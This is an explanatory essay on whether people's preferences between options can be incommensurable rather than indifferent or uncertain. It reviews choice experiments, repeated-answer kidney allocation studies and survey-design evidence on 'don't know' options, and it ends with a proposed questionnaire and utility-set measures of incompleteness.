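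The most interesting result comes from comparing two squares with two rectangles of almost exactly the same areas. People bet correctly about equally often, 58 per cent of the time for the squares and 55 per cent for the rectangles. But they gave 50 per cent for both squares half of the time, and for both rectangles only 18 per cent of the time. They gave a range in 32 per cent of the rounds with squares and 54 per cent with rectangles. Judging the squares requires comparing only one length, whereas one rectangle may be taller but narrower than the other. People seem to treat shapes as tied when they differ slightly in one dimension, and as impossible to rank when one is taller and the other is wider.

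### Offering people their own mixtures

Adeney tested the hedging explanation more directly by letting people choose a mixture they had already made. In a 2025 online experiment, 900 people compared pairs of lotteries with known odds. In the main version, they used a slider to mix each pair in steps of 10 per cent. Later they compared one of the original lotteries with their own mixture, and could mix again.

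Suppose a participant gave lottery A 70 per cent and lottery B 30 per cent, and must now divide the weight between that mixture and A. If she preferred the mixture to anything else on the slider, she should give it all or nearly all of the weight. If she was wavering between A and B but leaning towards A, she should lean towards A again, because the mixture is partly B. Economists call this second pattern stochastic choice.

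In half of their answers, people put all the weight on one lottery. Of the rest, just under 15 per cent fitted a preference for mixtures, less than the 18 per cent expected from random answers. About 76 per cent fitted stochastic choice, more than the 60 per cent expected from random answers, or 69 per cent after allowing for how people set the slider at first. When Adeney told another group that one of the two lotteries was their own earlier choice or one made for them, the share fitting a preference for mixtures rose to 24 per cent, which is above chance, so some people in the main version probably didn't recognise their own mixtures.

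These results count against hedging as the usual reason people mix lotteries with known odds. They are consistent with the 38 per cent in the Toronto experiment, because hedging is more useful when the odds are unknown, and Halevy and colleagues found only that hedging could explain those choices.

Adeney also finds little sign of incomplete preferences, but the test for them was weak. Participants could skip a question and receive a random mixture, which they did about 9 per cent of the time. Adeney reasoned that a person who cannot rank A and B should also be unable to rank A and a mixture of A and B, and so should skip again. Only 24 per cent did, compared with 6 per cent of those who had not skipped the first time. But a person who cannot rank two lotteries can set the slider somewhere in the middle instead of skipping, and Adeney accepts that skipping probably understates how many people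 were unsure of their preferences.

People with no ranking could also have given some of the answers that fitted stochastic choice. In the earlier example, law with an income score of 10 ranked above music on about 73 per cent of the permissible weights. A person might reasonably express this by setting the slider at 70 per cent law. If she then compared law with the resulting mixture, law would rank higher on the same weights, so she would set the slider at 70 per cent again. Adeney would count her answers as stochastic choice, although the two careers are incommensurable for her.

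### How much can choices prove?

A single forced choice cannot separate indifference from incommensurability. Some economists think that no behaviour can, and some set of complete preferences will fit almost any richer pattern of choices if we assume that people like to wait, keep their options open or let chance decide. But every inference from behaviour relies on assumptions to rule out other explanations. Even to conclude that a woman who picked law prefers it to music, we have to assume she noticed that music was available.

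Complete preferences could explain these results, but they would have to be strange. The 37 people who fitted dominant choice in Gerasimou's experiment would have to find putting off the decision worth 30p on some menus and not on others, in a pattern that happens to match a consistent but partial ranking of the gift cards. A participant who gives 45 to 55 per cent for both shapes would have to like mixing a bet with a lottery but dislike mixing the results, or rank gambles in a way that breaks even weak transitivity. Incomplete preferences are a simpler explanation in both cases, so the claim that choices can never reveal the distinction is too strong. The experiments are, however, better at showing that some people are not indifferent than at counting them.

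These experiments separate indifference from incomplete preferences in the economists' sense, which include uncertainty. In the Toronto experiment, one shape was larger and everyone wanted the prize, so a ruler would have ended the hesitation. Opening Cettolin and Riedl's urn and counting its contents would have done the same. Choices between headsets, gift cards or apartments leave more room for incommensurability. But a student who pays 30p to put off choosing between a bookshop gift card and a restaurant one may believe that neither ranking is right, or may not have worked out which she would enjoy more.

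## How can incommensurability be told apart from uncertainty?

Someone who can't say which of two careers is better may be unsure about any of three things. She may be missing facts, such as how much work a clarinettist can expect to find. She may know the facts but be unsure of her own preferences, because she has never found out how much she would mind a dull job. Or she may be unsure what is valuable, meaning how much artistic satisfaction should count against income in a good life, regardless of what she wants.

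Someone who knows all the facts about two options can still be uncertain which is better. This uncertainty is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that the merits of each option simply add up. Moon (2018), in *Value Incommensurability and Practical Reason*, argues that they often don't. Good grammar usually improves a novel, but correcting the dialect in *Huckleberry Finn* would spoil it. Confidence makes a teacher better up to a point and then makes her worse. A critic could therefore know two novels by heart and still not know how their merits combine. One novel might be better even though the two look incommensurable to the critic.

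Nielsen and Rigotti showed that ignorance of the odds was not the main reason people failed to rank the gambles in their study, but they did not rule out the other two kinds of uncertainty. The small-improvement test doesn't rule them out either, at least when participants are asked which option is better.

### Which is better, and which would you take?

Suppose A is equally likely to be 10 points better or 10 points worse than B, where points measure everything the respondent cares about. An experimenter then adds one point to A.

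| | If A was 10 points better | If A was 10 points worse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead over B | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| A's lead after the improvement | +11 | −9 | +1 |

The respondent knows that the improved A is better than the original A. But the chance that it is better than B is still one half, so she is as unsure as before which of the two is better. Only an improvement of more than 10 points would settle the question. She gives the same answers as someone who finds A and B incommensurable.

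If the experimenter asks which option she would take, her answer should change. If she maximises expected value, she should now take A because its average is a point higher, even though she still doesn't know whether it is better.

Now suppose the options are incommensurable, and A's lead runs from +10 to −10 depending on which of several permissible weights she uses. The improvement shifts this range to between +11 and −9. Since no single weight is correct, she isn't betting on which one is, and she may reasonably keep choosing B. A choice question can therefore separate this sort of uncertainty from incommensurability, but a judgement question like Messerli and Reuter's can't.

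In a choice question, only a refusal to switch to the improved A counts against uncertainty. Someone who takes the improved A may be uncertain, or she may find the options incommensurable and use the extra point as a tie-breaker. Even a refusal is ambiguous, because the person may have preferred B slightly from the start. If she thought B was two points better on average, one extra point for A would not change her mind.

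An experimenter can control for a lean toward one option by improving each option in turn. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes someone whose lack of preference survives this test. She has no preference between A and a slightly improved B, or between B and a slightly improved A. Suppose she is willing to take B over the improved A, and also A over the improved B. An expected-value maximiser would make the first choice only if B's expected value exceeded A's by at least the value of the improvement to A, and the second only if A's exceeded B's by at least the value of the improvement to B, which can't both be true. No other complete and transitive ranking could produce both choices either, provided she prefers each improved option to its original.

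### When the choice test fails

The test assumes that an uncertain respondent can attach a probability to each possibility. If she can't, she may behave like someone with incommensurable options. Suppose she knows only that the chance that A is better is between 40 and 60 per cent. After the improvement, A's average lead is −1 point if the chance is 40 per cent and +3 points if it is 60 per cent, so she still has no ranking. The same happens, with the signs reversed, if the experimenter improves B instead. She therefore passes the two-way test for incommensurability, even though learning which option is better would end her hesitation.

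Many of Cettolin and Riedl's participants responded to unknown odds in this way, and the pattern persisted when the experimenters varied the prize on the unknown urn. A choice test therefore works best when respondents know the odds or the outcomes are certain.

An experimenter who improves only one option can also mistake caution for incommensurability. Moon argues that people who don't understand how a value works have no probabilities to average, and should choose the option whose worst possible value is highest. If B is worth 50 points for certain, and A is worth either 40 or 60, such a person takes B. She still takes B when A's possible values rise to 41 and 61, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that she finds the options incommensurable. The experimenter can catch this mistake by improving B, because the person still won't take A.

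Uncertainty can also hide incommensurability. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents a puzzle of Hare's in which a coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes contains a voucher for a skiing holiday and which contains a different prize. One of the boxes also contains a little extra. Suppose the chooser finds the two prizes incommensurable, and the extra would make no difference if she could see inside. Since she can't, each box gives her an even chance of each prize, and Hare thinks she should take the one with the extra. If she does, she responds to a small improvement even though she finds the prizes incommensurable. A survey that describes its options in too little detail could have the same effect, because respondents wouldn't know exactly what they were choosing between.

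Since choice tests can fail in both directions, researchers need other evidence. They can supply missing facts, ask people how confident they are, repeat the question, or allow more time. The table shows how each should affect a respondent who at first can't rank two options.

| Test | Unsure of the facts | Unsure of her preferences or of what is valuable | Finds the options incommensurable |
|---|---|---|---|
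| Supply the missing facts | She ranks them | She may still be unsure | She still doesn't rank them |
| Ask for confidence | She thinks one ranking is right but doubts which | The same | She may be confident that no ranking is right |
| Repeat the question | Her answer changes if she learns something | Her answers settle as she works it out | Her answers may keep varying |
| Allow time to deliberate | It helps if she can find out more | Her doubt shrinks | Her hesitation persists, unless she just decides |

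### Supplying the missing facts

This test has the clearest logic but the least data. An experimenter could easily run it on the gambles in which Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payouts behind symbols, by revealing the payouts to everyone who said "I don't know" and counting how many still couldn't rank the gambles.

With moral or personal choices, it is harder to know which facts are missing. The closest evidence comes from the interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Four participants said they needed more information to reach a firm judgement, and that it might change their initial one. They never received that information, so we don't know whether it would have changed their judgements.

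Another four participants changed their minds about what mattered while explaining their reasons, without learning anything new about the patients. One came to treat the hours a patient could work after the transplant as a sign of the patient's quality of life. This guess about the facts changed the participant's view about value, so uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about value may be hard to separate even in one person's reasoning.

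Someone who can't rank two options even when she has the relevant facts may still be unsure of her preferences or of what is valuable.

### Asking how confident people are

Environmental economists have long asked people how sure they are of their answers, because many people have never thought about what they would pay to protect a species or a landscape. In a common format, respondents see a list of prices and say how certain they are that they would pay each one. *Ambivalent statements in contingent valuation studies* (Svedsater, 2007) used this format with 111 students at the London School of Economics. The students considered annual donations of 11 different amounts, from £2 to £400, to a campaign to save the African elephant. For each amount, they chose one of seven answers, from "definitely sure that I will pay" to "definitely sure that I will not pay". The answers in between included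 90, 75 and 50 per cent certainty.

The students were unsure over a very wide range of amounts. Svedsater estimated that half of the 37 who answered the standard version would definitely pay £5.40, but that half would definitely refuse only once the amount reached £199.50. The average donation was £7 if only "definitely" counted as a yes, and £54 if a 25 per cent chance of paying was enough.

We can tell from these figures that a plain yes or no hides a lot of doubt, but not what the doubt is about. A student who is 50 per cent sure that she will pay £30 may not know what she can afford next year, or whether the campaign will work. She may also think that money and elephants have no common scale, but she can't say so with any of the seven answers. Evans, Flores and Boyle (2002) argue that graded answers give a different kind of information from a yes or no, which is a good reason not to treat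 "50 per cent sure" as half a preference.

Svedsater tested whether the doubt came from conflicting considerations that people hadn't separated. Another 37 students first agreed or disagreed with seven statements, including that the elephant was worth something to them, that poachers and other responsible parties should pay, and that policy shouldn't depend on what the public will pay. This might have reduced such doubt, but their range was almost the same, from £5.80 to £209.20. Reminding someone of a conflict doesn't resolve it, though, so the result is compatible with both uncertainty and incommensurability.

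Experimental economists have developed a more exact measure. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked 500 people what sum of money they valued as much as a lottery ticket. They then asked how certain people were that the ticket's value to them really lay within 50 cents of that sum. In 83 per cent of cases, people were less than 100 per cent certain.

This measure captures more than noise. When people valued the same ticket twice, their reported uncertainty was similar both times (a correlation of 0.70). The more uncertain they were, the more their two valuations differed, although this correlation was only 0.27. Uncertainty also rose when Enke and Graeber made the arithmetic harder, for example by writing a 10 per cent chance as "(7×6/2 − 11)%".

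That last result is a problem for anyone who wants to use the measure to find incommensurability, since awkward arithmetic doesn't change how two things compare. In another experiment, people estimated the chance that a ball came from one of two bags. Probability theory gives a correct answer to that question and nothing about it is incommensurable, yet people reported some uncertainty in 93 per cent of cases. Enke and Graeber caution that their measure can't identify the sources of the uncertainty, which may include people not knowing their own preferences.

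The wording also assumes that there is a best decision to be uncertain about. Enke, Graeber and colleagues, who have measured cognitive uncertainty in over 30 further experiments, define it as doubt about whether a decision was the best one given the person's preferences and information. Someone who finds two options incommensurable may be sure that neither was best. If she has to state as a percentage how certain she is that her decision was best, she will probably give a low figure, and so will someone who is merely confused.

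A confidence question could separate incommensurability from uncertainty if it asked about the comparison itself. Respondents could say how likely they think it is that A is better, that B is better, that the two are equally good, and that none of these is true. Respondents who are uncertain should divide their confidence among the first three, while those who find the options incommensurable should put most of it on the last. Some will divide their confidence between the last answer and the first three. Moon imagines a voter who is 80 per cent confident that one of the first three relations holds between two candidates, though she can't tell which, and 20 per cent confident that the candidates are incommensurable.

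### Asking the same question again

If a respondent is still working out her preferences, her answers should become more consistent with practice, whereas they may keep changing if she is picking arbitrarily between incommensurable options. The best data on repeated answers come from a research group that studies how people think scarce kidneys should be allocated. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants compared 60 pairs of imaginary patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

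In the larger of their two studies, which analysed answers from 52 people, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, the number of elderly relatives who depended on them, how long they had been on the waiting list, how many hours they could work afterwards, and their weight. Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and over 99 per cent of answers favoured the same patient. The other three divided people. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years, was underweight, had one dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but was obese, had no dependents and had waited three years. People chose the first patient 53 per cent of the time.

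People departed from their usual answer at most 1 per cent of the time on the easy pairs and between 12 and 14 per cent of the time on the difficult ones. Of the 52 participants, 47 varied their answer to at least one of the six. These variations were not slips, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Most people were clearly not choosing at random. Someone who picked at random each time would give their more frequent answer about 59 per cent of the time over 20 repetitions, but the average for the difficult pairs was between 86 and 88 per cent. Roughly that average could come from a group in which about a third picked at random and the rest always gave the same answer, or from a group in which everyone moderately favoured one option.

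Boerstler and colleagues found that answers were less stable when the two patients were closer in a score based on the weights implied by each respondent's other choices. The correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43. Haste did not explain the changes, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair described above). The number of differences between the patients did not explain them either. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed in all five respects, but nearly all the differences favored the same patient.

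Close scores can't establish that a participant is nearly indifferent. The score uses one fixed set of weights for each participant, so two patients can score close together either because they are nearly alike or because each has large advantages that cancel out. In the second case, the participant may be indifferent, be unsure of the right weights, or think that several sets of weights are acceptable. Participants had to choose one of the patients every time, so they couldn't report which of these applied.

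*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, varied the amount of conflict. It analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. In two of the six repeated pairs, one patient was ahead in seven of eight respects. In two more, each patient was ahead in two respects and they tied on the rest, and in the last two, each was ahead in four. People changed their answers between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and significantly more often when there was more conflict. This fits incommensurability, but it fits uncertainty about the weights equally well, as with the gambles and the apartments.

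Changes over time could be more revealing. Kingsley (2006) describes earlier experiments in which people became more consistent as they worked through a long series of paired choices, apparently refining their preferences. Similarly, the statistical models that Keswani and colleagues fitted to each session of the kidney study showed that about half of the participants increasingly relied on a few characteristics. The others continued to use many. The least stable group, of 153 people, also kept changing how much weight they gave each characteristic.

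Neither pattern shows whether people were uncertain or found the patients incommensurable. People who come to rely on fewer characteristics may be discovering what they care about. But they may also be tired, or they may have found the patients incommensurable and adopted a simple rule to get through the survey. Walasek and Brown would expect people to adopt such a rule when values have no common scale. People whose answers never settle may find the patients incommensurable, or may need more than two weeks to make up their minds. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why people changed, and that researchers also need to ask for reasons.

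An experimenter could at least test whether people are discovering a preference or creating one. Suppose some participants first see pairs that draw attention to waiting time, and others first see pairs that draw attention to years of life. If each person has a preference to discover, both groups should end up with similar answers. If people are instead creating a preference by settling on a rule they didn't have to adopt, their final answers should depend more on which pairs they saw first.

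### Allowing time to deliberate

When people are asked twice, they may remember their first answer and repeat it. Svedsater notes that earlier valuation studies found people fairly consistent over as long as nine months, but he suspects that memory was partly responsible. He avoided this problem with his remaining 37 students by showing them the question and telling them not to answer yet. They had seven to ten days to think about it, and he encouraged them to discuss it with friends and relatives.

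| | Answered at once | Answered after 7–10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Half would definitely pay | £5.40 | £3.90 |
| Half would definitely refuse | £199.50 | £102.70 |
| Average donation, counting only "definitely" | £7.25 | £6.46 |
| Average donation, counting 25 per cent certainty | £53.89 | £29.66 |

The range of amounts over which students were unsure was about half as wide for those who had a week to think as for those who answered at once, mostly because the upper limit was lower. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower one fell less sharply, from 37 to 26.

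We would expect this kind of narrowing if students were uncertain about their preferences, so at least some of the original doubt was probably uncertainty. The remaining doubt could also be uncertainty rather than incommensurability, because a longer wait might have reduced it further, and students who still didn't know their future income couldn't have worked it out by reflection. The two columns also describe different people, so they don't show how much any one student's doubt shrank.

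Deliberation can also end a hesitation without revealing a ranking. Given a week, someone might commit herself to one option, as Chang recommends, and then report a firm preference just as if she had discovered one. Continued hesitation is again the more informative result. The longer people hesitate while trying to decide, the less likely it is that they have an ordinary preference they haven't yet noticed.

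### Could every hard comparison be hidden ignorance?

A defender of the epistemic view, on which one of the three familiar relations always holds, can accept all of these results. On this view, if people have the facts and still can't rank two careers, they don't know how to weigh those facts. If they are confident that neither career is better, they are overconfident. If a year of thought doesn't help, they are unable to find the answer. And if they refuse a small improvement in both directions, their ignorance gives them no probabilities to bet with, which is how Moon describes ignorance about value. The epistemic view can explain any pattern of answers, so no survey could refute it.

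Chang uses a hiring case to cast doubt on the view that one of two candidates must be better or the two must be equal. The members of a philosophy department's hiring committee study everything that two candidates have written, discuss it at length, and all conclude that neither is more talented and that they are not equally talented. If the view were right, every expert on the committee would have made the same mistake. Moon replies that they could all fail to understand how the parts of philosophical talent combine, and that their agreement would count for much only if such cases were common and the members agreed for the same reasons. Few committees are likely to meet that standard. Moon concludes that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to tell real incommensurability from ignorance, and that we should usually give some credence to both.

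Chang's other case is harder to answer. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. It is strange to tell her that one does taste better to her but she will never know it. Moon points out that even taste is complicated, since it depends on memories and the time of day, and that people don't have the same authority over moral or legal questions as they do over how things taste to them. Both points are fair, but the case still shows that the epistemic view is less convincing about preferences than about value. There might be an undiscoverable truth about which career is better, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a woman to prefer a career in law if the preference never affected what she said, chose or felt, however much she learned and however long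 she thought.

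## How should a survey offer the answer and count it?

When a survey offers an answer that lets respondents avoid choosing, they can pick it without thinking about the question. Someone who ticks "I cannot compare these" may have weighed two careers and found that no ranking is right, or she may just want to finish the survey. The psychologist Jon Krosnick calls this kind of shortcut satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out an accurate one. Researchers have mostly studied it with "don't know" and "no opinion" answers to political questions, but an incommensurability option carries the same risk.

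### Do "don't know" answers hide real opinions?

Far more people answer "don't know" when a survey lists it as an option. The Federal Judicial Center's survey guide for American judges puts the usual increase at 20 to 25 percentage points, citing experiments reported in 1981 by the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, found the same effect online when they asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed various policies. Among a random half who could answer "don't know", 15 per cent of responses were "don't know" or blank. The other half could decline only by skipping a question, and 10 of their 19,240 responses were blank.

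If the extra "don't knows" come from people who would otherwise guess, then listing the answer should remove guesses and make the remaining opinions more consistent with each other. Schuman and Presser mostly did not find this. In more than 20 experiments, the option significantly changed the relationship between two attitudes only three times, and one of those changes weakened it. *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys* (Krosnick, 2002) describes a similar result from a survey that asked people whether they would pay a stated amount in extra taxes to prevent oil spills. Fewer people agreed as the price rose, and the price affected answers just as much among people who had to give an opinion as among those who could decline. If having to give an opinion had made more people guess, the price would have affected that group's answers less.

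The option also seems to attract people who want to save effort. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) reports nine experiments in three household surveys, in which the least educated respondents were the most likely to use it. According to Krosnick's review, such answers also become more common towards the end of a questionnaire, when people are probably getting tired.

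Many people who say they have no opinion evidently lean one way. The best evidence comes from Gilljam and Granberg's study of attitudes to nuclear power, which Krosnick also reviews. Fifteen per cent of respondents chose "no opinion" on one question, but most of them answered two later questions that didn't offer that option. Those later answers correctly predicted 76 per cent of their votes in a referendum, compared with 94 per cent for everyone else.

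However, a vote is also a forced choice. Someone who finds the cases for and against nuclear power incommensurable still has to vote one way or the other. If she answers on the basis of safety when an interviewer presses her, she will probably vote on that basis too. Her answer would then predict her vote even though she had no ranking before the interview.

People often decline to answer because they have mixed feelings, which Krosnick counts among the reasons for pressing them. In a 1984 analysis by Smith, 61 per cent of people who declined had no opinion, 34 per cent said they were not sure or that it depended, and 5 per cent had an opinion but didn't know how to express it. On capital punishment, Klopfer and Madden found that ambivalence was a more common reason for declining than lack of interest or uncertainty. A pollster forecasting an election should press people with mixed feelings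 for an answer, but a researcher looking for incommensurability who does so will lose the people she is looking for. However, someone with mixed feelings may still be able to rank the options.

Elkjær and Wlezien also give a reason to think that pressing respondents for an answer may distort the results. When low-information respondents had to give an opinion on the estate tax, they split almost evenly between keeping and abolishing it. When they could say "don't know", only 39 per cent of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it. Well-informed respondents hardly changed, which suggests that some of the less informed had been guessing. One participant complained that an answer on this tax was "forced and therefore invalid". But the pattern did not appear on three of the eight questions, and across all respondents the average shift was only one percentage point (p = 0.12).

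So some people who answer "don't know" have an opinion, and some who are forced to choose don't. A survey can let people decline to choose, then ask those who decline which option they would pick if they had to, and record both answers. The second answer may help to predict behaviour, but it should not replace the first.

### One list or two questions?

The simplest format is a single list of five answers: the respondent prefers A, prefers B, finds them exactly as good, doesn't know which she prefers, or finds that neither is better although they are not equal. *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior* supports including each answer, noting that people with neutral or mixed views may say "don't know" when no other answer fits. The drawback is that three of the answers avoid a choice and sound rather alike.

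Adding answer options doesn't guarantee that people will use them as intended. *Middle alternatives revisited* (2012) examines what people mean by "neither agree nor disagree". Interviewers asked members of the British public about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food, then asked anyone who answered "neither" whether they had no opinion or one "right in the middle". Depending on the topic, 69 to 84 per cent of them said they had no opinion, and only 13 to 26 per cent said they were in the middle.

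In a second survey, adding "don't know" to the list made that answer seven percentage points more common on the European Commission, but people said "neither" just as often. *Middle alternatives revisited* suggests that people who said "neither" when they had no opinion were saving face, since they were more interested in politics or science than those who admitted having none. The topics were deliberately obscure, and people may be less embarrassed when no interviewer is present. Still, the follow-up question revealed a difference that the longer list did not, which favors asking in two steps.

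A survey can ask "Which do you prefer?", offer A, B and "I don't prefer either", and then ask those who choose the third option why. This is safer than first asking whether respondents have a preference. The Federal Judicial Center's guide warns against asking people whether they have an opinion before asking what it is, because this discourages some who do have one.

If only people who decline to choose get a second question, picking A or B at random becomes the quickest way through the survey. Everyone should therefore get a second question, which can ask those who state a preference how strong it is.

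The wording of the answers matters as much as their number. Most people don't know the word "incommensurable", and "incomparable" is worse, because in everyday English an incomparable singer is far better than the rest. "I cannot compare these" is plainer, but Chang would say it is false of options on a par, and people also naturally say it when they lack information. A better answer spells out what the respondent thinks: "I have thought about it, and neither is better for me, but they are not equally good." Experimenters do not appear to have compared these wordings directly.

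A short phrase in the question can also change who declines to choose. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked Dutch adults which of two life situations they would choose "without a doubt". The only other answer was "I don't know", so that was the accurate answer both for people who had a slight preference and some doubt and for people who were exactly indifferent.

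Respondents also need practice. Burone and Decancq began with an example and a training question, and they excluded people whose answers were inconsistent or implausibly fast. But an example in which a sensible person declines to rank two careers may encourage respondents to copy her, and a long explanation may put them off, as Nielsen and Rigotti found with their payment rule. Researchers can measure either effect by giving the training to a random half of respondents. The Federal Judicial Center's guide also recommends testing a questionnaire on 25 to 75 people and varying the order of the answers.

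### A sample questionnaire

The following questionnaire is a proposal based on this evidence and is untested as a whole. Respondents imagine renting an apartment for a year. The apartments differ only in monthly rent and length of commute. For each pair, the survey asks, "Which apartment do you prefer?"

- Apartment A
- Apartment B
- I don't prefer either

Anyone who picks an apartment then says how strongly she prefers it. Anyone who doesn't is asked which statement comes closest to her reason:

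- They are exactly as good as each other for me.
- One of them may be better for me, but I don't know which.
- I have thought about it, and neither is better for me, but they are not equally good.
- None of these, or I would rather not answer.

Before the first pair, respondents read about three people choosing between holidays and pick the statement that fits each person. One of them, Maria, knows all she wants to know about two holidays. She doesn't prefer either, and still wouldn't if one cost slightly less, so the third statement is the right one for her. Respondents who pick the wrong statement see a short explanation and try again.

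They then compare these pairs:

| Pair | Apartment A | Apartment B | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | €700, 20 minutes | €700, 20 minutes | Exactly as good |
| Dominated | €700, 20 minutes | €780, 35 minutes | Prefers A |
| Missing facts | 20 minutes, rent hidden | 20 minutes, rent hidden (one costs €650 and the other €800) | Doesn't know which is better |
| Facts supplied | €650, 20 minutes | €800, 20 minutes | Prefers A |
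| Improvement alone | €590, 50 minutes | €600, 50 minutes | Prefers A |
| Hard pair | €600, 50 minutes | €1,000, 5 minutes | Any |
| Hard pair, A improved | €590, 50 minutes | €1,000, 5 minutes | Depends on the respondent |
| Hard pair, B improved | €600, 50 minutes | €990, 5 minutes | Depends on the respondent |

The pair of apartments with hidden rents is the most useful check on the incommensurability option. The apartments are the same except that one is cheaper, so a respondent who chooses this option is using it to report not knowing which is better. "Exactly as good" is a more understandable mistake, as it was when Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payouts. Once respondents see the rents, they should choose the cheaper apartment without hesitating.

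The three versions of the hard pair have no right answers, because no pair of apartments is incommensurable for everyone. Here the pattern matters:

| Respondent | Hard pair | A improved | B improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Exactly as good | Prefers A | Prefers B |
| Unsure what she prefers | Doesn't know which is better | Still doesn't know, or prefers A | Still doesn't know, or prefers B |
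| Finds them incommensurable | Neither is better, and they are not equal | Same answer | Same answer |
| Saving effort | Any answer that avoids a choice | Same answer | Same answer |

A respondent who is saving effort can be identified from the easy pairs, because she will avoid choosing there too. A respondent appears to have used every answer correctly if she passes the easy pairs, prefers paying €590 to paying €600 for the same journey, and follows one of the first three patterns. She may still have mistaken uncertainty for incommensurability, so the survey could add the confidence question described earlier or repeat the hard pair a week later.

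The question about the improvement alone should come before the hard pairs or go to different people, to avoid the order effect that Reuter and Messerli found. The other pairs can appear in random order, as long as those with revealed rents come after those with hidden rents.

Researchers should not exclude someone for a single slip. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants got 11 per cent of their dominated pairs wrong. If mistakes are independent, using two dominated pairs and excluding only those who miss both would wrongly remove about 1 per cent of careful respondents, instead of 11 per cent with a single pair. Publishing the results with and without the people who fail would also help, since strict checks may remove a larger share of less educated respondents.

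### Counting people who cannot compare

Suppose that 100 people answer a question, of whom 40 prefer A, 30 prefer B and 30 say they cannot compare the two. A's support depends on how the researcher treats the last group:

| Treatment of the 30 | A's support | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 40 of 70, or 57% | They would divide like everyone else, or don't count |
| Split them evenly | 40 + 15, or 55% | Half of them belong with A |
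| Leave them open | Between 40% and 70% | None |

The first two figures make A look like the majority's choice, but only 40 people said they preferred it. Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment shows how much this can matter. Support for the policies they asked about averaged 67.3 per cent when people could not answer "don't know" and 58.8 per cent of all respondents when they could. On the estate tax, the majority for abolition disappeared when "don't know" was offered, and "don't know" became the most common answer.

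A researcher who drops "don't know" answers also gives better-informed people more weight without meaning to. In the same experiment, offering the option raised "don't know" answers by more than 20 percentage points among people who knew little about politics, and by about 10 among those who knew a lot.

The range from 40 to 70 per cent is safer, but its meaning depends on why the 30 people declined. If they are all uncertain, each may have a preference they have not yet discovered, and A's true support lies somewhere in the range. If they find the options incommensurable, there is no true figure, and the range shows only what the result could be if they had to choose. The complete result is that 40 prefer A, 30 prefer B and 30 prefer neither.

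Splitting is most reasonable for people who are indifferent, since they value both options equally. Recording indifference, uncertainty and incommensurability separately lets a researcher split only the indifferent responses. If 10 of the 30 people fall into each group, A's support would then be between 45 and 65 per cent.

A larger sample would not narrow such a range. With 100 respondents, the figure of 40 per cent who prefer A has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and with 10,000 the margin is about one point. But if 30 per cent still decline, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is still 30 points. The survey can still support a conclusion that holds across the whole range. For example, if 60 of 100 respondents had preferred A and 10 had preferred B, A would have a majority however the researcher counted the other 30.

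### Using a set of utility functions

Researchers often want a model of each person's preferences that also covers pairs she has not seen, not just a count for each pair. They can give each person a set of utility functions, as Aumann did, and model her as preferring one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. A single utility function can't represent incommensurability because it ranks all the options.

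Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give the example of a patient choosing between 20 more years of life at 70 per cent quality and 15 years at 90 per cent. One utility function might multiply years by quality, and another might square the quality first, so that poor health counts for more:

| Treatment | Years × quality | Years × quality squared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years at 70% | 14.0 | 9.8 |
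| 15 years at 90% | 13.5 | 12.15 |
| 25 years at 70% | 17.5 | 12.25 |

If both functions are acceptable to the patient, she has no ranking of the first two treatments. But she prefers 25 years at 70 per cent to 15 years at 90 per cent, because both functions rank it higher.

The patient's answers do not determine how to average the two functions into a single ranking, because the units of a utility function are arbitrary. Averaging the numbers as they stand favors 15 years at 90 per cent, by about 12.8 to 11.9. Dividing every number in the last column by ten leaves that function's ranking unchanged, but the average then favors 20 years at 70 per cent, by about 7.5 to 7.4.

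Karni and Vierø propose ways to measure how incomplete a person's preferences are. Suppose a ticket gives her an even chance of $100 or nothing. If she values money at face value, the ticket is worth $50 to her. If the value of money to her rises with its square root, the ticket is worth $25, because half of the square root of 100 is 5, which is the square root of 25. If she accepts both ways of valuing money, she prefers the ticket to any sure sum below $25, prefers any sure sum above $50 to the ticket, and cannot rank the sums in between against the ticket. The width of this range, $25, is Karni and Vierø's measure of taste incompleteness.

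They measure incomplete beliefs in a similar way, but use known chances instead of sure amounts of money. For example, a bet might pay $100 if the Word of the Day is a verb. If a person thinks any chance from 30 to 40 per cent is reasonable, she cannot rank the bet against a lottery that pays the same prize with a chance in that range. The width of the range, 10 percentage points, measures how incomplete her beliefs are. Karni and Vierø prove that, in their model, this width does not depend on the prize or on how she feels about risk.

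Their overall measure combines the two sources into the range of sure sums she cannot rank against the bet. With the same beliefs and the same two utility functions, the bet is worth as little as $9 (a 30 per cent chance and the square root) and as much as $40 (a 40 per cent chance and face value), so the range is $31 wide. If the prize were $10, the range would be only $3.10 wide. A survey that compares people by this measure must therefore offer them all the same bet.

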